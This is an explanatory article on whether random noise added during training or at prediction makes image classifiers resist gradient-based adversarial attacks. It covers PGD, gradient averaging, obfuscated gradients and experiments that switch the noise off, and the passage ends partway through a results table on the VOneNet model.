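# Training noise and inference noise as defences against white-box attacks: what attacks with the noise switched off show

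## Gradient attacks and the places where a network can be noisy

An adversarial example is an input that has been deliberately and slightly altered so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output for it. The input is usually a photograph. The altered copy looks the same to a person, but an image classifier that labels the original "panda" gives the copy some other label. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) coined the term and found that images altered to fool one network often fool others that have a different number of layers or learned from different examples. The weakness persists. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) uses the same definition and, going by its title, finds the problem in most networks of the standard type for images.

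Many researchers have tried to defend classifiers by adding random noise inside the network during training, prediction, or both. These networks often keep more of their accuracy under attack, but the reason is much less clear. It matters because, under some of the possible explanations, the advantage would disappear against a more careful attacker.

### Budgets, norms and what the attacker knows

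An attacker with no limit on changes could replace the panda with a cat, so every test fixes a perturbation budget ε, which is the most the altered input x′ may differ from the original x. The size of the difference depends on the norm, so a value of ε is meaningful only when the norm is stated. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the image. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs widely used in this literature, has images of 32 × 32 colour pixels, or 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A common L∞ budget there is 8/255, about 0.031. Changing every number by that amount gives an L2 norm of about 1.74. Changing one number by 0.5 gives a smaller L2 norm, 0.5, but an L∞ norm about sixteen times the budget.

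A white-box attacker knows the network's architecture and weights and can compute its gradients. If the network is random, the attacker also knows the distribution of the noise, but not the values the network will draw when it makes its prediction. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) set this limit on the attacker's knowledge in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. A black-box attacker sees only the network's inputs and outputs, and has to use less direct methods, such as attacking a substitute network and hoping that the attack also works on the original.

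Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly after an attack of a stated size. Clean accuracy is the share it classifies correctly with no attack.

### One step, then many

Training a network means adjusting its weights θ to lower a loss L(θ, x, y), which is high when the output for input x disagrees with the correct label y. A gradient attack holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input to raise the loss. Backpropagation computes the gradient ∇ₓL, which gives how fast the loss changes as each number in the image increases.

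The simplest version is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Every input value moves by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. Their explanation is that small changes add up. If a unit computes a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m, a perturbation matched to the signs of the weights shifts that sum by εmn. With n = 3,072, m = 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the shift is about 0.96, although each input moves by only about 0.031. If a coin toss decides whether each input moves up or down by ε, the changes mostly cancel. When the weights all have the same magnitude, the typical shift is then smaller by a factor of √n, here about 55, which leaves about 0.017.

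Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps in place of one large one. Each step has size α, and after each step a projection Π puts the image back inside the budget:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here is one such step on an invented three-pixel image, with ε = 0.03 in the L∞ norm and α = 0.02. The attack has already taken one step from the original image.

| | Original | Now | Gradient | After the step | Allowed range | After projection |
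|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 | 0.50 | 0.52 | +0.8 | 0.54 | 0.47 to 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Pixel 2 | 0.20 | 0.18 | −0.1 | 0.16 | 0.17 to 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Pixel 3 | 0.99 | 1.00 | +0.3 | 1.02 | 0.96 to 1.00 | 1.00 |

Pixels 1 and 2 overshoot the budget, so the attacker moves them back to its edge. Pixel 3 reaches the largest value a pixel can hold. The attacker then computes the gradient at the new point and repeats the process. Each step uses only the sign of the gradient, so pixel 2, with a weak gradient of −0.1, gets a step of the same size as pixel 1. This matters once the gradient is noisy.

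Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD from many random points within the perturbation budget and found that the runs ended at different images with very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, and PGD has been the default test ever since. Its results still depend on how strong an attack is run. One of their CIFAR-10 networks scored 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the network's accuracy against the best perturbation in the budget, and a weak attack sets that bound too high.

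Some papers on noise instead use the Carlini–Wagner attack, which minimises the size of the perturbation plus a constant c times a term that falls as the network comes closer to misclassifying. The attack sets no fixed limit on perturbation size, so papers report either the network's accuracy at a given c or the average perturbation size the attacker needed.

### Adversarial training, the usual yardstick

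The best-known defence involves no noise at all. Adversarial training attacks the network during training and teaches it the correct labels for the attacked images. Mądry and colleagues write it as a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

minimise over θ the average of ( max over δ within the budget of L(θ, x + δ, y) )

PGD approximates the inner maximum, and ordinary training does the outer minimisation. The network that gave the three figures above was trained this way and has a clean accuracy of 87.3%. Athalye and colleagues later attacked the method as hard as they could and reduced its accuracy to 47%, close to what its inventors had claimed. These figures date from 2017 and 2018 and have since been surpassed, but *Faults That Fortify* (Omidi, Tahmasivand and colleagues, 2026) still ranks the method among the strongest defences available.

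Goodfellow and colleagues had tried an early form of adversarial training with FGSM examples, and they also tested random noise as a control. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, their undefended network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples, and adversarial training brought this down to 17.9%. Two other networks, trained on images with random noise of the same maximum size, misclassified 86.2% and 90.4%, so the noise gave almost no protection. Because of the cancellation worked out above, random noise rarely points in a direction that hurts the network, so the network learns little from it. The result covers only input noise, on one small dataset with one large perturbation budget, and it doesn't rule out a benefit from noise deeper in the network.

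Adversarial training also complicates the comparison, because several noisy defences include it. The fair baseline for such a defence is the same network with the same adversarial training and no noise.

### Where the noise enters, and when

*Parametric Noise Injection* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2018) describes the basic method, which is to replace a number v in the network with v + λz. Here z is drawn from a normal distribution, and λ, which their method learns, sets the strength of the noise. The number v can be part of the input, an activation (the output of a unit in an inner layer) or a weight.

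Published defences add noise in all of these places. At the input, *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017) resizes and pads each image at random. To make the activations noisy, *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues) adds Gaussian noise before every convolution and combines several noisy predictions. *Adv-BNN* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2018) makes the weights random by learning a mean and a spread for each weight and drawing new weights on every run. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) randomises the path through the network. It builds blocks of parallel channels, each with its own weights, and a random switch picks one channel per block.

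When to add noise is a separate choice from where to add it. Random resizing is applied only at prediction. Its designers entered it in the contest described in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), and listed the fact that it needs no extra training as one of its advantages. Omidi and colleagues instead use noise only during training. They train on a graphics processor running below its normal voltage, which causes tiny random errors throughout the arithmetic, and then run the finished network at normal voltage without noise.

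Most designs that add Gaussian noise use it in both training and inference, because a network trained without noise often performs poorly when noise is added at inference. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) reports that noise with a standard deviation of just 0.02, added only at test time, reduced a network to random guessing, and that training with noise was necessary to restore its clean accuracy. Results for designs that use both therefore do not show how much of any robustness comes from training noise and how much from inference noise.

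### What noise does to the attacker's gradient

A noisy network computes f(x, z), where z stands for all the random values in that run, so the loss gradient also depends on z. An attacker who computes the gradient once gets one draw from a distribution. If the earlier gradient of −0.1 for pixel 2 is only an average, and single draws are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 0.4, then one draw has the wrong sign about 40% of the time. Since PGD uses only signs, each wrong sign moves the pixel a full step in the wrong direction.

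The obvious remedy is to average. In gradient averaging, each attack step follows the mean gradient over k draws of the noise:

ḡ = (1/k) · ( ∇ₓL(f(x, z₁), y) + … + ∇ₓL(f(x, zₖ), y) )

With k = 16, the standard deviation for pixel 2 drops from 0.4 to 0.1, and the chance of a wrong sign drops to about 16%. This averaging is also called expectation over transformation (EOT). *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for a different purpose, to make objects that fool a classifier from any viewpoint, and averaged over random camera angles and lighting. A standard classifier labelled one of these objects, a 3D-printed turtle, "rifle" in 82% of photographs. A separate literature covers how many draws an attacker needs against a noisy network.

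Averaging leaves a second difficulty in place. The attacker computes the perturbation against one set of noise draws, and the network then classifies the result with another set. Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, work out what this mismatch is worth. If the network's scores are linear in the input, the correct class stays ahead of a rival exactly when

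margin / ( ‖g‖ · cos φ ) > ‖δ‖

The margin is the gap between the two scores, and g is the gradient of that gap, both taken in the network that makes the prediction. The perturbation is δ, and φ is the angle between δ and the direction that closes the gap fastest. If the margin is 1 and ‖g‖ is 2, a perturbation with φ = 0 needs length 0.5 to reach the boundary. At 60° it needs length 1.0, and at 90° or more no length is enough. In this linear setting, an attacker can reduce φ to zero when the network is deterministic, but finite samples almost always leave some angle when it is random. Real networks are not linear, so the formula is only a local approximation for them, though Däubener and Fischer also prove a weaker, one-way version for smooth networks.

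They also caution that it matters whether the attacker averages scores or gradients. If a network averages its scores over several draws before it picks a label, the gradient of the loss on those averaged scores equals the mean of the single-draw gradients only if the loss is linear in the scores, and cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is not linear.

### Obfuscated gradients, 2018

Researchers already used the term "gradient masking" for defences that deny an attacker useful gradients even though adversarial inputs still exist. Athalye and colleagues introduced the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that results from how the defence is built. They traced it to operations with no usable derivative, computations so deep that the gradient vanishes or explodes, and randomness at prediction time, which gives an attack that uses a single noise sample a poor estimate of the true gradient.

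They then examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof, and seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their attacks broke six of those seven completely and the other in part. They classified two as relying on randomness, one that dropped activations at random and the random resizing described above. Both fell to 0% accuracy once the attack averaged over the noise.

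The paper also lists symptoms of masking: a single-step attack beats an iterated one, a black-box attack beats a white-box one, an attack with no limit on perturbation size fails to reach 100% success, raising the limit does not increase success, or random search finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed. None of these should happen if the gradient is a good guide for the attack. The authors warned that the symptoms might not catch every case. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022), which examines parametric noise injection, makes a stronger criticism, as its title shows.

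### Three explanations of one number

Suppose a noisy network scores 40% under PGD where its noise-free twin scores 10%. What has the noise done?

Training with noise may have changed the weights. For small Gaussian noise of variance σ², Liu and colleagues show in the random self-ensemble paper that the average training loss is roughly the noise-free loss plus (σ²/2) times the trace of the loss's second-derivative matrix with respect to the noise. Training with noise therefore penalises sharp curvature, and a flatter function should be harder to push over a decision boundary. They also interpret the penalty as a limit on how fast the loss can change with the input, but that step assumes a convex loss, which deep networks do not have. If the benefit does come from the changed weights, it should remain when the noise is switched off.

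Alternatively, noise may protect the network by changing it from one draw to the next. Wang and colleagues argue that a successful perturbation has to exploit a weakness common to all the random variants of a network, which is strictly harder than finding a weakness in one. That requirement is too strong, because the attacker only needs a perturbation that fools a majority of the draws, as the Adv-BNN paper notes. If no such perturbation exists within the budget, the protection is real even against an attacker with a perfect estimate of the average gradient, but it disappears when the noise is switched off.

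The gradient may instead be masked, in which case a perturbation within the budget does fool the network on most draws, but the attack failed to find it. *Comment on "Adv-BNN"* (2019) states that a network that appears robust either is robust or faced an attack that was incomplete or rested on assumptions that do not fit the network. If the gradient is masked, the 40% reflects the weakness of the attack, and a better attack would lower it.

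The evidence designers usually offer fits more than one of these explanations. Wang and colleagues measured how widely the input gradient varied in several random networks and found that a wider spread went with better defence under PGD. The attack failed 29% of the time against the deterministic network, 40% against one with Gaussian noise and 70% against their largest switching network. Either a moving target or a masked gradient would produce that pattern. More than one explanation can also be true at once. Liu and colleagues say the noise in random self-ensemble makes filters more stable during training and fools gradient-based attacks at prediction. All three explanations predict the same higher robust accuracy as long as the noise stays on from training through to scoring.

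## What switching the noise off during an attack can show

A researcher can separate these explanations by switching the noise off at one stage while leaving it on at another. The three stages are training the network, computing the attacker's gradients, and classifying the attacked image.

### Three switches

Let A(t, a, s) be the robust accuracy when noise is on (1) or off (0) in training (t), the attacker's gradient (a) and scoring (s). The type of attack, the budget and the test images stay the same throughout. Five of the eight combinations are useful here.

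| | Training | Attacker's gradient | Scoring | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A(0,0,0) | off | off | off | An ordinary network under an ordinary attack |
| A(1,0,0) | on | off | off | What noisy training did to the weights |
| A(1,1,1) | on | on | on | The noisy defence as deployed |
| A(1,0,1) | on | off | on | The deployed defence against an attacker who deletes the noise from a private copy |
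| A(0,1,1) | off | on | on | Noise added to a network after training |

Two differences between these numbers come up throughout the literature, although few papers name them:

training effect = A(1,0,0) − A(0,0,0)

inference effect = A(1,1,1) − A(1,0,0)

In the earlier example, the network scored 40% with noise and its noise-free twin scored 10%. Suppose the network scores 32% when the noise is off during both the attack and the scoring. Then the training effect is 22 points and the inference effect is 8. The 22 points can't come from random gradients during the attack or random predictions during scoring, because the noise is off at both stages. If the network instead scores 11% with the noise off, 29 of the 30 points depend on noise at prediction time. The quenched-noise attack can't show whether those 29 points come from real protection or a masked gradient.

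A(1,0,1) helps with that second question. It also measures a realistic attack, unlike A(1,0,0), since nobody deploys the noise-free version. A white-box attacker can remove the noise from a copy of the network, compute a perturbation there and submit it to the noisy original. If accuracy is lower under this attack than under one that follows the noisy gradient, so that A(1,0,1) is below A(1,1,1), the noisy attack missed more damaging perturbations. That is direct evidence of masking, and the lower figure is the better estimate of the defence's robustness.

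The opposite result, a high A(1,0,1), is much weaker evidence. The attack may have failed only because it computed the gradient without noise, at an unrepresentative point. For example, a unit that outputs zero for any negative input has zero gradient at an input of −0.5, so a noise-free attack gets no information about it. With noise of standard deviation 1, the same unit is active on 31% of draws, so averaging the gradient over many draws would provide that information.

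Adding noise only after training, A(0,1,1), shows what inference noise can do when the weights weren't trained with it. Wang and colleagues come close to measuring this with stochastic activation pruning, which randomly drops the outputs of some units at prediction. PGD failed 29.4% of the time against the network with pruning and 29.2% of the time without it. But the pruning was very mild, changing clean accuracy by only 0.01 points, so the result is little evidence about stronger noise.

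In *Decoherence as Defence and the Magnitude of Noise Regularisation*, Filardo (2026) claims that, in general, noise applied only at inference does not by itself harden a model trained without it. The models are simulated quantum circuits that detect network intrusions. The noise multiplies the response of a model's score to the input by a positive factor, 0.216 for a three-layer circuit at the stronger of two noise settings. An L∞ attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so this scaling doesn't change the attack's direction. Circuits trained with the noise were more robust than noise-free ones, which Filardo attributes mainly to a different decision boundary. The support is fairly thin, with seven training runs and p = 0.04 against 20-step PGD. The argument also depends on the noise acting as a plain scaling factor, and noise inside an image classifier generally does more than scale the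 response.

### Two meanings of "quenched"

*Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (Dapello, Marques and colleagues, 2020) describes VOneNet, a network that imitates an early stage of the visual system and has noise in both training and inference. The paper refers to "quenching stochasticity during the adversarial attack", which means switching the noise off. Taken literally, this phrase and the paper's introduction both describe removing the noise only during the attack, which would be A(1,0,1). But according to the caption of the results figure, the noise was off during both attack and inference, which is A(1,0,0). The caption is more specific, and it fits the conclusion about learned representations that the paper draws from the result.

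Physicists use "quenched" differently, to describe randomness that is still present but fixed. In a spin glass, for instance, the strengths of the interactions between atoms are random, but they stay the same while the atoms' magnetic orientations change.

The counterpart in an attack on a neural network is a frozen-noise attack. The attacker draws one noise sample z and keeps it for every step, so the noise no longer makes the gradient vary from step to step. But the resulting perturbation is fitted to that sample, and the network predicts with a different one. *Adversarial Robustness through Random Weight Sampling* (2023) points out that if the perturbation transfers poorly, the white-box attack in effect becomes a black-box one.

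Confusing the two kinds of attack can lead readers to misinterpret results. Wang and colleagues tested an attack they call "fixed randomness" on four defences. For activation pruning, dropout and Gaussian noise, they removed the source of randomness, which makes it a quenched-noise attack. Their own switching network has no noise-free version, because every input must pass through one channel or another. They therefore fixed a single path, which makes it a frozen-noise attack. Their description implies that they scored the results with the randomness back on.

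Against the three defences with a noise-free version, the attack worked about as well as averaging ten gradients per step, with a tenth of the computation. Against the switching network, it did worse than the standard white-box attack. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a central model from which all the variants derive. That is plausible, but it also means that the attack's weak result on the switching network can't be counted as passing the test the other three defences faced. Removing Gaussian noise let the attacker optimise against the middle of the distribution, whereas freezing one path meant optimising against just one of many networks.

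### A linear classifier, worked through

A linear classifier is simple enough that both effects can be calculated by hand. It computes a score w · x from features x and weights w, and predicts the sign of the score. The correct label y is +1 or −1, and the margin y(w · x) is positive when the prediction is right. Training minimises the squared loss (y − w · x)².

Now add noise η to the features during training, independent for each feature, with mean zero and variance σ². The loss becomes (y − w · x − w · η)². On averaging over the noise, the cross term disappears because η has mean zero, and the mean of (w · η)² is σ² times the sum of the squared weights:

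average noisy loss = (y − w · x)² + σ²‖w‖²

Training with noise is therefore the same as training without it and adding a penalty for large weights. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013) describes this equivalence between feature noise and ridge regression as well known, and notes that it is exact for linear regression. (The loss there has a factor of ½, so the penalty does too.) The penalty here, σ²‖w‖², also matches the curvature penalty from the random self-ensemble paper, which is σ²/2 times the trace of the loss's second-derivative matrix. For the squared loss here, that trace is 2‖w‖².

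The penalty shrinks some weights more than others. When features are uncorrelated, the noise multiplies the weight on each one by v/(v + σ²), where v is the mean square of that feature. A feature with v = 100σ² loses about 1% of its weight, and a feature with v = σ² loses half. Noisy training therefore mostly cuts the weights on features with small values, which an attacker can swamp with a small change. The unevenness matters because if every weight shrank by the same factor, the margin and the attacker's effect on it would shrink together, and no prediction would change.

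Consider a test point on which the classifier trained without noise has a margin of 0.9. The absolute weights add up to ‖w‖₁ = 10. Of that total, 2 is on strong features, which contribute 0.7 to the margin, and 8 is on faint features, which contribute the other 0.2. An L∞ attack with ε = 0.1 moves every feature by 0.1 in the harmful direction and so lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁:

without training noise: 0.9 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1, wrong

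Suppose noisy training leaves the strong weights almost unchanged and halves the faint ones. The margin falls to 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8 and ‖w‖₁ falls to 2 + 4 = 6:

with training noise: 0.8 − 0.1 × 6 = +0.2, right

The clean margin got worse, and the margin after the attack got better. The noise was off in the attack and in the scoring for both margins, so both changes come purely from training.

Switching the noise back on for scoring adds w · η to the score. This term has a standard deviation of σ‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the L2 norm of the weights. If the noise is normally distributed and this standard deviation is 0.4, a point at +0.2 after the attack is half a standard deviation on the right side of the boundary. The classifier therefore gets it right on 69% of draws, compared with every time when the noise was off. It gets a point at −0.2 right on 31% of draws, compared with never when the noise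 was off.

The gradient of the score is w on every draw, so an attacker who lowers the score directly finds the best perturbation whether the noise is on or off. If a weak attack leaves 80 of 100 points with a score of +0.2 and 20 with a score of −0.2, noise during scoring lowers robust accuracy from 80% to about 62%. If a strong attack reverses those proportions, the same noise raises robust accuracy from 20% to about 38%. The inference effect can therefore be negative or positive without any gradient masking.

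*Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (2018) reports that, in real networks, added noise mainly lowers accuracy when attacks are small and helps when they are stronger. However, a positive inference effect under a strong attack is not very impressive in itself, because a two-class classifier that ignores its input and picks a class by coin toss has a robust accuracy of 50% against every possible attack. Some of the benefit of noise may be of this kind, so readers need to see clean accuracy alongside robust accuracy to judge it.

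Some noisy defences average the scores over several draws before predicting, which removes much of the effect. With nine draws, the standard deviation falls from 0.4 to 0.13, and the model classifies the two points correctly 93% and 7% of the time. A report of an inference effect therefore needs to include the number of draws per prediction.

### Why the two effects depend on the order

The training effect and the inference effect always sum to the total gain, A(1,1,1) − A(0,0,0), because A(1,0,0) cancels. This makes the split look more natural than it is. The definitions switch on the training noise before the prediction noise, but the reverse order is equally valid.

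The linear classifier shows how much this can matter. The version trained without noise has larger weights, so the same noise disturbs its score more, say with a standard deviation of 0.5 where the other had 0.4. At a margin of −0.1 it is then right on 42% of draws. If every test point behaves like this one, the four accuracies are:

| | No noise in attack or scoring | Noise in attack and scoring |
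|---|---|---|
| Trained without noise | 0% | 42% |
| Trained with noise | 100% | 69% |

If noisy training is added first, it gains 100 points, and inference noise then takes away 31. If inference noise is added first, it gains 42 points, and noisy training adds another 27. The total gain is 69 points either way, but inference noise looks harmful in the first order and helpful in the second. Measuring each effect separately from the noise-free network would give gains of 100 and 42, which add up to more than twice the actual gain from using both.

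In practice the interaction is often in the opposite direction. If a network trained without noise can only guess when noise is added at prediction, A(0,1,1) is close to chance. Inference noise then looks useless or harmful on that network, although it may help one that has learned to cope with noise. Reporting all four accuracies avoids having to choose an order. If a paper reports only three and omits A(0,1,1), its "share due to training" applies to one particular order.

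### From weights to slopes

A version of the linear result also holds for deep networks, although they have no single weight vector to shrink. *Quantum machine learning* (2017) credits Bishop (1995) with the first direct link between training noise and regularisation. For a feed-forward network with squared error, training on noisy inputs is equivalent, up to the order of the noise variance, to training on clean inputs with Tikhonov regularisation, a penalty that favours smooth functions. *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (2020) derives the same type of penalty for Gaussian noise injected into networks, where it acts on the first derivatives of the function the network computes. The linear penalty is a special case, since the derivative of w · x with respect to x is w.

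It is reasonable to expect a training effect from smaller gradients, but how large it should be is less clear. One reason is that the noise penalises the squared length of the gradient, while an L∞ attack exploits the sum of its absolute values. On a CIFAR-10 image, a gradient of length 1 concentrated on one input value lets an attacker with ε = 8/255 shift the score by 0.03. If the same length is spread evenly over all 3,072 values, the shift is 1.74. Noise of equal variance on every input penalises the two gradients equally, so its protection is better suited to L2 attacks than to the L∞ attacks that most papers use.

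The strength of the penalty also depends on the loss. For logistic regression, *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* gives an approximate penalty proportional to ‖w‖² times the sum of p(1 − p) over the training examples, where p is the predicted probability. A prediction of 0.5 adds 0.25 to that sum and a prediction of 0.99 adds about 0.01, so the penalty shrinks as the model becomes more confident in its training examples.

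Dropout, which randomly sets quantities to zero, has a similar form. Filardo derives it for circuits in which each adjustable rotation θ drops out with probability p during training:

penalty = ½ p(1 − p) × the sum of θ² × (curvature of the loss in θ)

The factor p(1 − p) is largest at p = ½, so raising the dropout rate above ½ weakens the penalty. Over 30 training runs, dropout reduced the gap between training and test accuracy by about 0.01. This result concerns ordinary generalisation rather than attacks, but it shows that noise can have exactly the predicted effect on the weights and still change very little.

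### What the test leaves open, and how to check

Switching the noise off removes only the masking that randomness causes. A gradient can be useless for other reasons, and the most common is a saturated loss. With two classes and cross-entropy loss, the gradient is proportional to 1/(1 + eᵐ), where m is the correct class's score minus the wrong class's score. At m = 5 the factor is about 0.007, which doesn't hinder a sign-based attack. At m = 110, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the factor to zero, and PGD stops moving. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant would cause this without changing any predictions.

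Noisy training might even encourage a kind of masking that has nothing to do with random draws. If the noise has a fixed size, a network can reduce the noise's influence by enlarging the signal to which it is added, and larger signals can mean larger scores. The loss would then be flat for the noise-free attack, and A(1,0,0) would be too high. The apparent training effect would be a result of this masking.

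One control for saturation is to attack the gap between the scores directly, since that gap doesn't saturate. Wang and colleagues did this by using the Carlini–Wagner loss in PGD. Against their switching network at ε = 8/255, this attack succeeded 54.5% of the time, compared with 51.1% for ordinary PGD. The difference is small, so saturation accounted for little of the result there. Another control is to divide all the scores by a constant in the attacker's copy of the network.

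If the function is flat around the image, changing the loss won't help, and the attack has to start from somewhere else. *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* checks for masking in this way, by testing the noisy defence on images that fool the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. If these transferred images succeed more often than the white-box attack, the gradient was limiting that attack. Otherwise the check is inconclusive, because images made to fool one network may not fool another.

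When a network trained with noise runs without it, its layers also receive inputs unlike those they were trained on. Noise with a mean of zero no longer has a mean of zero after it passes through a nonlinear unit. If a unit that outputs zero for negative inputs has an input of exactly zero and noise of standard deviation 1, its average output is 0.40 during training but 0 with the noise off. Batch normalisation causes a further mismatch because it rescales activations using averages recorded during training. If signal and noise each have a variance of 1, the recorded standard deviation is 1.41. Without the noise, the rescaled activations have a standard deviation of 0.71, whereas the next layer was trained on a standard deviation of 1.

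Filardo's dropout inherently causes this kind of shift. With p = ½, the average rotation is θ/2 during training, but the circuit uses the full θ at prediction. Ordinary dropout avoids this by rescaling.

A shift like this can bias A(1,0,0) in either direction, because it may cause errors unrelated to the attack or may shrink the activations and flatten the loss. A researcher should therefore report clean accuracy with the noise off, and repeat the quenched-noise attack after re-estimating the batch-normalisation statistics on noise-free training images, with the weights unchanged.

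A frozen-noise attack is a further check if the scoring uses the same frozen draw. The network is then deterministic, but its activations keep the spread they had in training. If the result, averaged over several frozen draws, agrees with A(1,0,0), that suggests the shift did little damage. Disagreement is harder to interpret, because a frozen draw also pushes scores across the boundary, as scoring noise did in the linear example.

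A training effect can pass these checks and still disappear under a better attack. Like any measured robust accuracy, A(1,0,0) and A(0,0,0) are upper bounds, so the difference between them is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true effect. If the attack works less well on the smoother, noise-trained network, the difference will be too large. In *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021) address this by varying the number of PGD steps and the step size separately for each condition. They report the lowest accuracy that any setting produced, which is fairer than using one setting for all. They also argue that a gain that remains with the noise off cannot be explained simply by noise masking the gradient. That is correct, but the gradient could still be bad for other reasons.

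The measured training effect also depends on the perturbation budget ε. At a tiny ε both networks get nearly everything right, and at a huge ε both get everything wrong, so the effect is close to zero at either end. It is largest at some ε in between, and a paper that reports only that value will make noisy training look more effective than it is at other budgets. A curve of accuracy against ε for each network shows how the effect varies, and whether noisy training increased the perturbation that the network can withstand by ten per cent or by a factor of four.

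Unlike the other two switches, changing the training switch means training a second network. Two networks trained in the same way from different random starting points will also differ somewhat. In Filardo's experiments, the gap between training and test accuracy varied by about 0.03 from run to run, three times the effect of the noise. An earlier study based on single runs had found a difference between two kinds of noise, but that difference disappeared across 30 runs. Training several networks of each kind and reporting the spread of results controls for this variation.

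The two kinds of network should also be the same in everything except the noise. Wang and colleagues, for example, added dropout when training their Gaussian-noise network because they found that noise alone did not prevent overfitting. Unless the comparison network had the same dropout, the difference between the two would reflect the combined effect of noise and dropout.

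## The simulated visual cortex network VOneNet

Dapello and colleagues designed VOneNet to imitate the brain, but the experiments they published in 2020 also bear on why noise helps. They measured three of the four accuracies needed to separate a noisy network's advantage into the effect of noise during training and the effect of noise during inference.

The researchers measured how well the internal activity of each of 30 image classifiers predicted the responses of 102 neurons in macaque V1, the first stage of visual processing in the cortex. Classifiers that predicted V1 better kept more of their accuracy under small white-box attacks (r = 0.85). This correlation led the researchers to build VOneNet, which replaces the first layers of a standard classifier with a model of V1.

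### The fixed front end and its noise

The front end's weights stay fixed during training. The front end begins with 512 Gabor filters, each responding to stripes of a particular orientation and width in one small patch of the image. The designers drew the orientations, widths and patch sizes at random from distributions measured in monkeys.

Half the filters feed simple cells, which output zero for any negative response. The other half feed complex cells, each of which combines two filters whose stripes are offset by a quarter of a cycle. If the two filters' responses are q₁ and q₂, the cell outputs √((q₁² + q₂²)/2). When stripes in the image shift sideways, one response falls as the other rises, so the output hardly changes.

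The last stage adds noise. A real V1 neuron that sees the same image twice fires a different number of spikes each time, and the variance of the count roughly equals its mean, as in a Poisson distribution. Poisson draws are whole numbers, which would break the attacker's gradient and make the network look more robust than it is. The designers therefore used Gaussian noise with the same variance. For a unit with response r and a standard normal draw z:

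noisy response = r + √r · z

The effect of this noise on a unit depends on the scale of r. VOneNet rescales the responses to match macaque averages over 25 milliseconds, which are 0.324 spikes when the monkey sees an image and 0.073 when it does not. At r = 0.324, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.57, which is larger than the response itself. A single unit is therefore very unreliable, and the later layers have to pool information from many of the front end's 1.6 million units.

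The designers also tried longer windows. The average response over 200 milliseconds is 1.38 spikes and the noise has a standard deviation of 1.17, so relative to the response, the noise is about half as large as with the shorter window. Robustness changed only slightly and tended to be a little higher with shorter windows, so the exact strength of the noise seems to matter little within this range.

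A trainable layer after the front end reduces the 512 channels to the number the rest of the classifier expects. The main version, VOneResNet50, uses the remaining layers of ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, and is trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The noise is on during both training and prediction. Training can't change the front end, so any effect of training must come from the later layers.

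### How the researchers attacked it

Dapello and colleagues ran PGD under three norms, with two budgets for each. The budgets were 1/1020 and 1/255 for L∞, 0.15 and 0.6 for L2, and 40 and 160 for L1. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. Each attack took 64 steps, each 1/32 of the budget in size, on the same 5,000 ImageNet validation images.

These budgets are small. An L∞ budget of 1/255 is one brightness level in an ordinary digital image, and 1/1020 is a quarter of a level, too small a change for a normal screen to display. The researchers chose the lower budgets so that ordinary networks would perform differently from one another. The higher budgets, four times as large, reduced ordinary networks to near-chance accuracy.

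The noise complicates the attacker's gradient even at a single unit. The derivative of the noisy response with respect to r is 1 + z/(2√r). At r = 0.324, this is negative when z is below −1.14, which happens in about 13% of draws. The researchers kept this derivative intact and averaged ten gradients at every step.

Averaging several gradients per step lowered VOneResNet50's mean accuracy over the six attacks only from 52.8% to 51.1%, but it lowered accuracy under the L∞ attack at 1/255 from 36.4% to 30.3%. Using one gradient per step would therefore have overstated robustness to that attack by at least six points.

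In a revision posted in October 2020, the researchers also searched over step sizes and numbers of gradient samples, using 500 images at the same L∞ budget. The strongest setting, with 128 samples per step, lowered VOneNet's accuracy from 29.15% to 26.0%. Running 1,000 steps lowered it by another half a point, and restarting from five to ten random points didn't lower it further. Ordinary ResNet50 scored 0.8%. Random gradients can't plausibly account for a 25-point gap that remains after this much averaging, although all of these checks are versions of PGD.

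VOneResNet50's accuracy also fell steadily to zero as the perturbation budget grew, as expected if the gradient is informative. The network matched ResNet50's accuracy under perturbations about four times as large. At an L∞ budget of 4/255, its accuracy was close to chance too.

### Noise in training and noise at prediction

Averaged over the six attacks, the results were:

| Network | Noise in training | Noise in attack | Noise in scoring | Robust accuracy |
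|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet50 | off | off | off | 16.4% |
| VOneResNet50 trained without noise | off | off | off | 20.5% |
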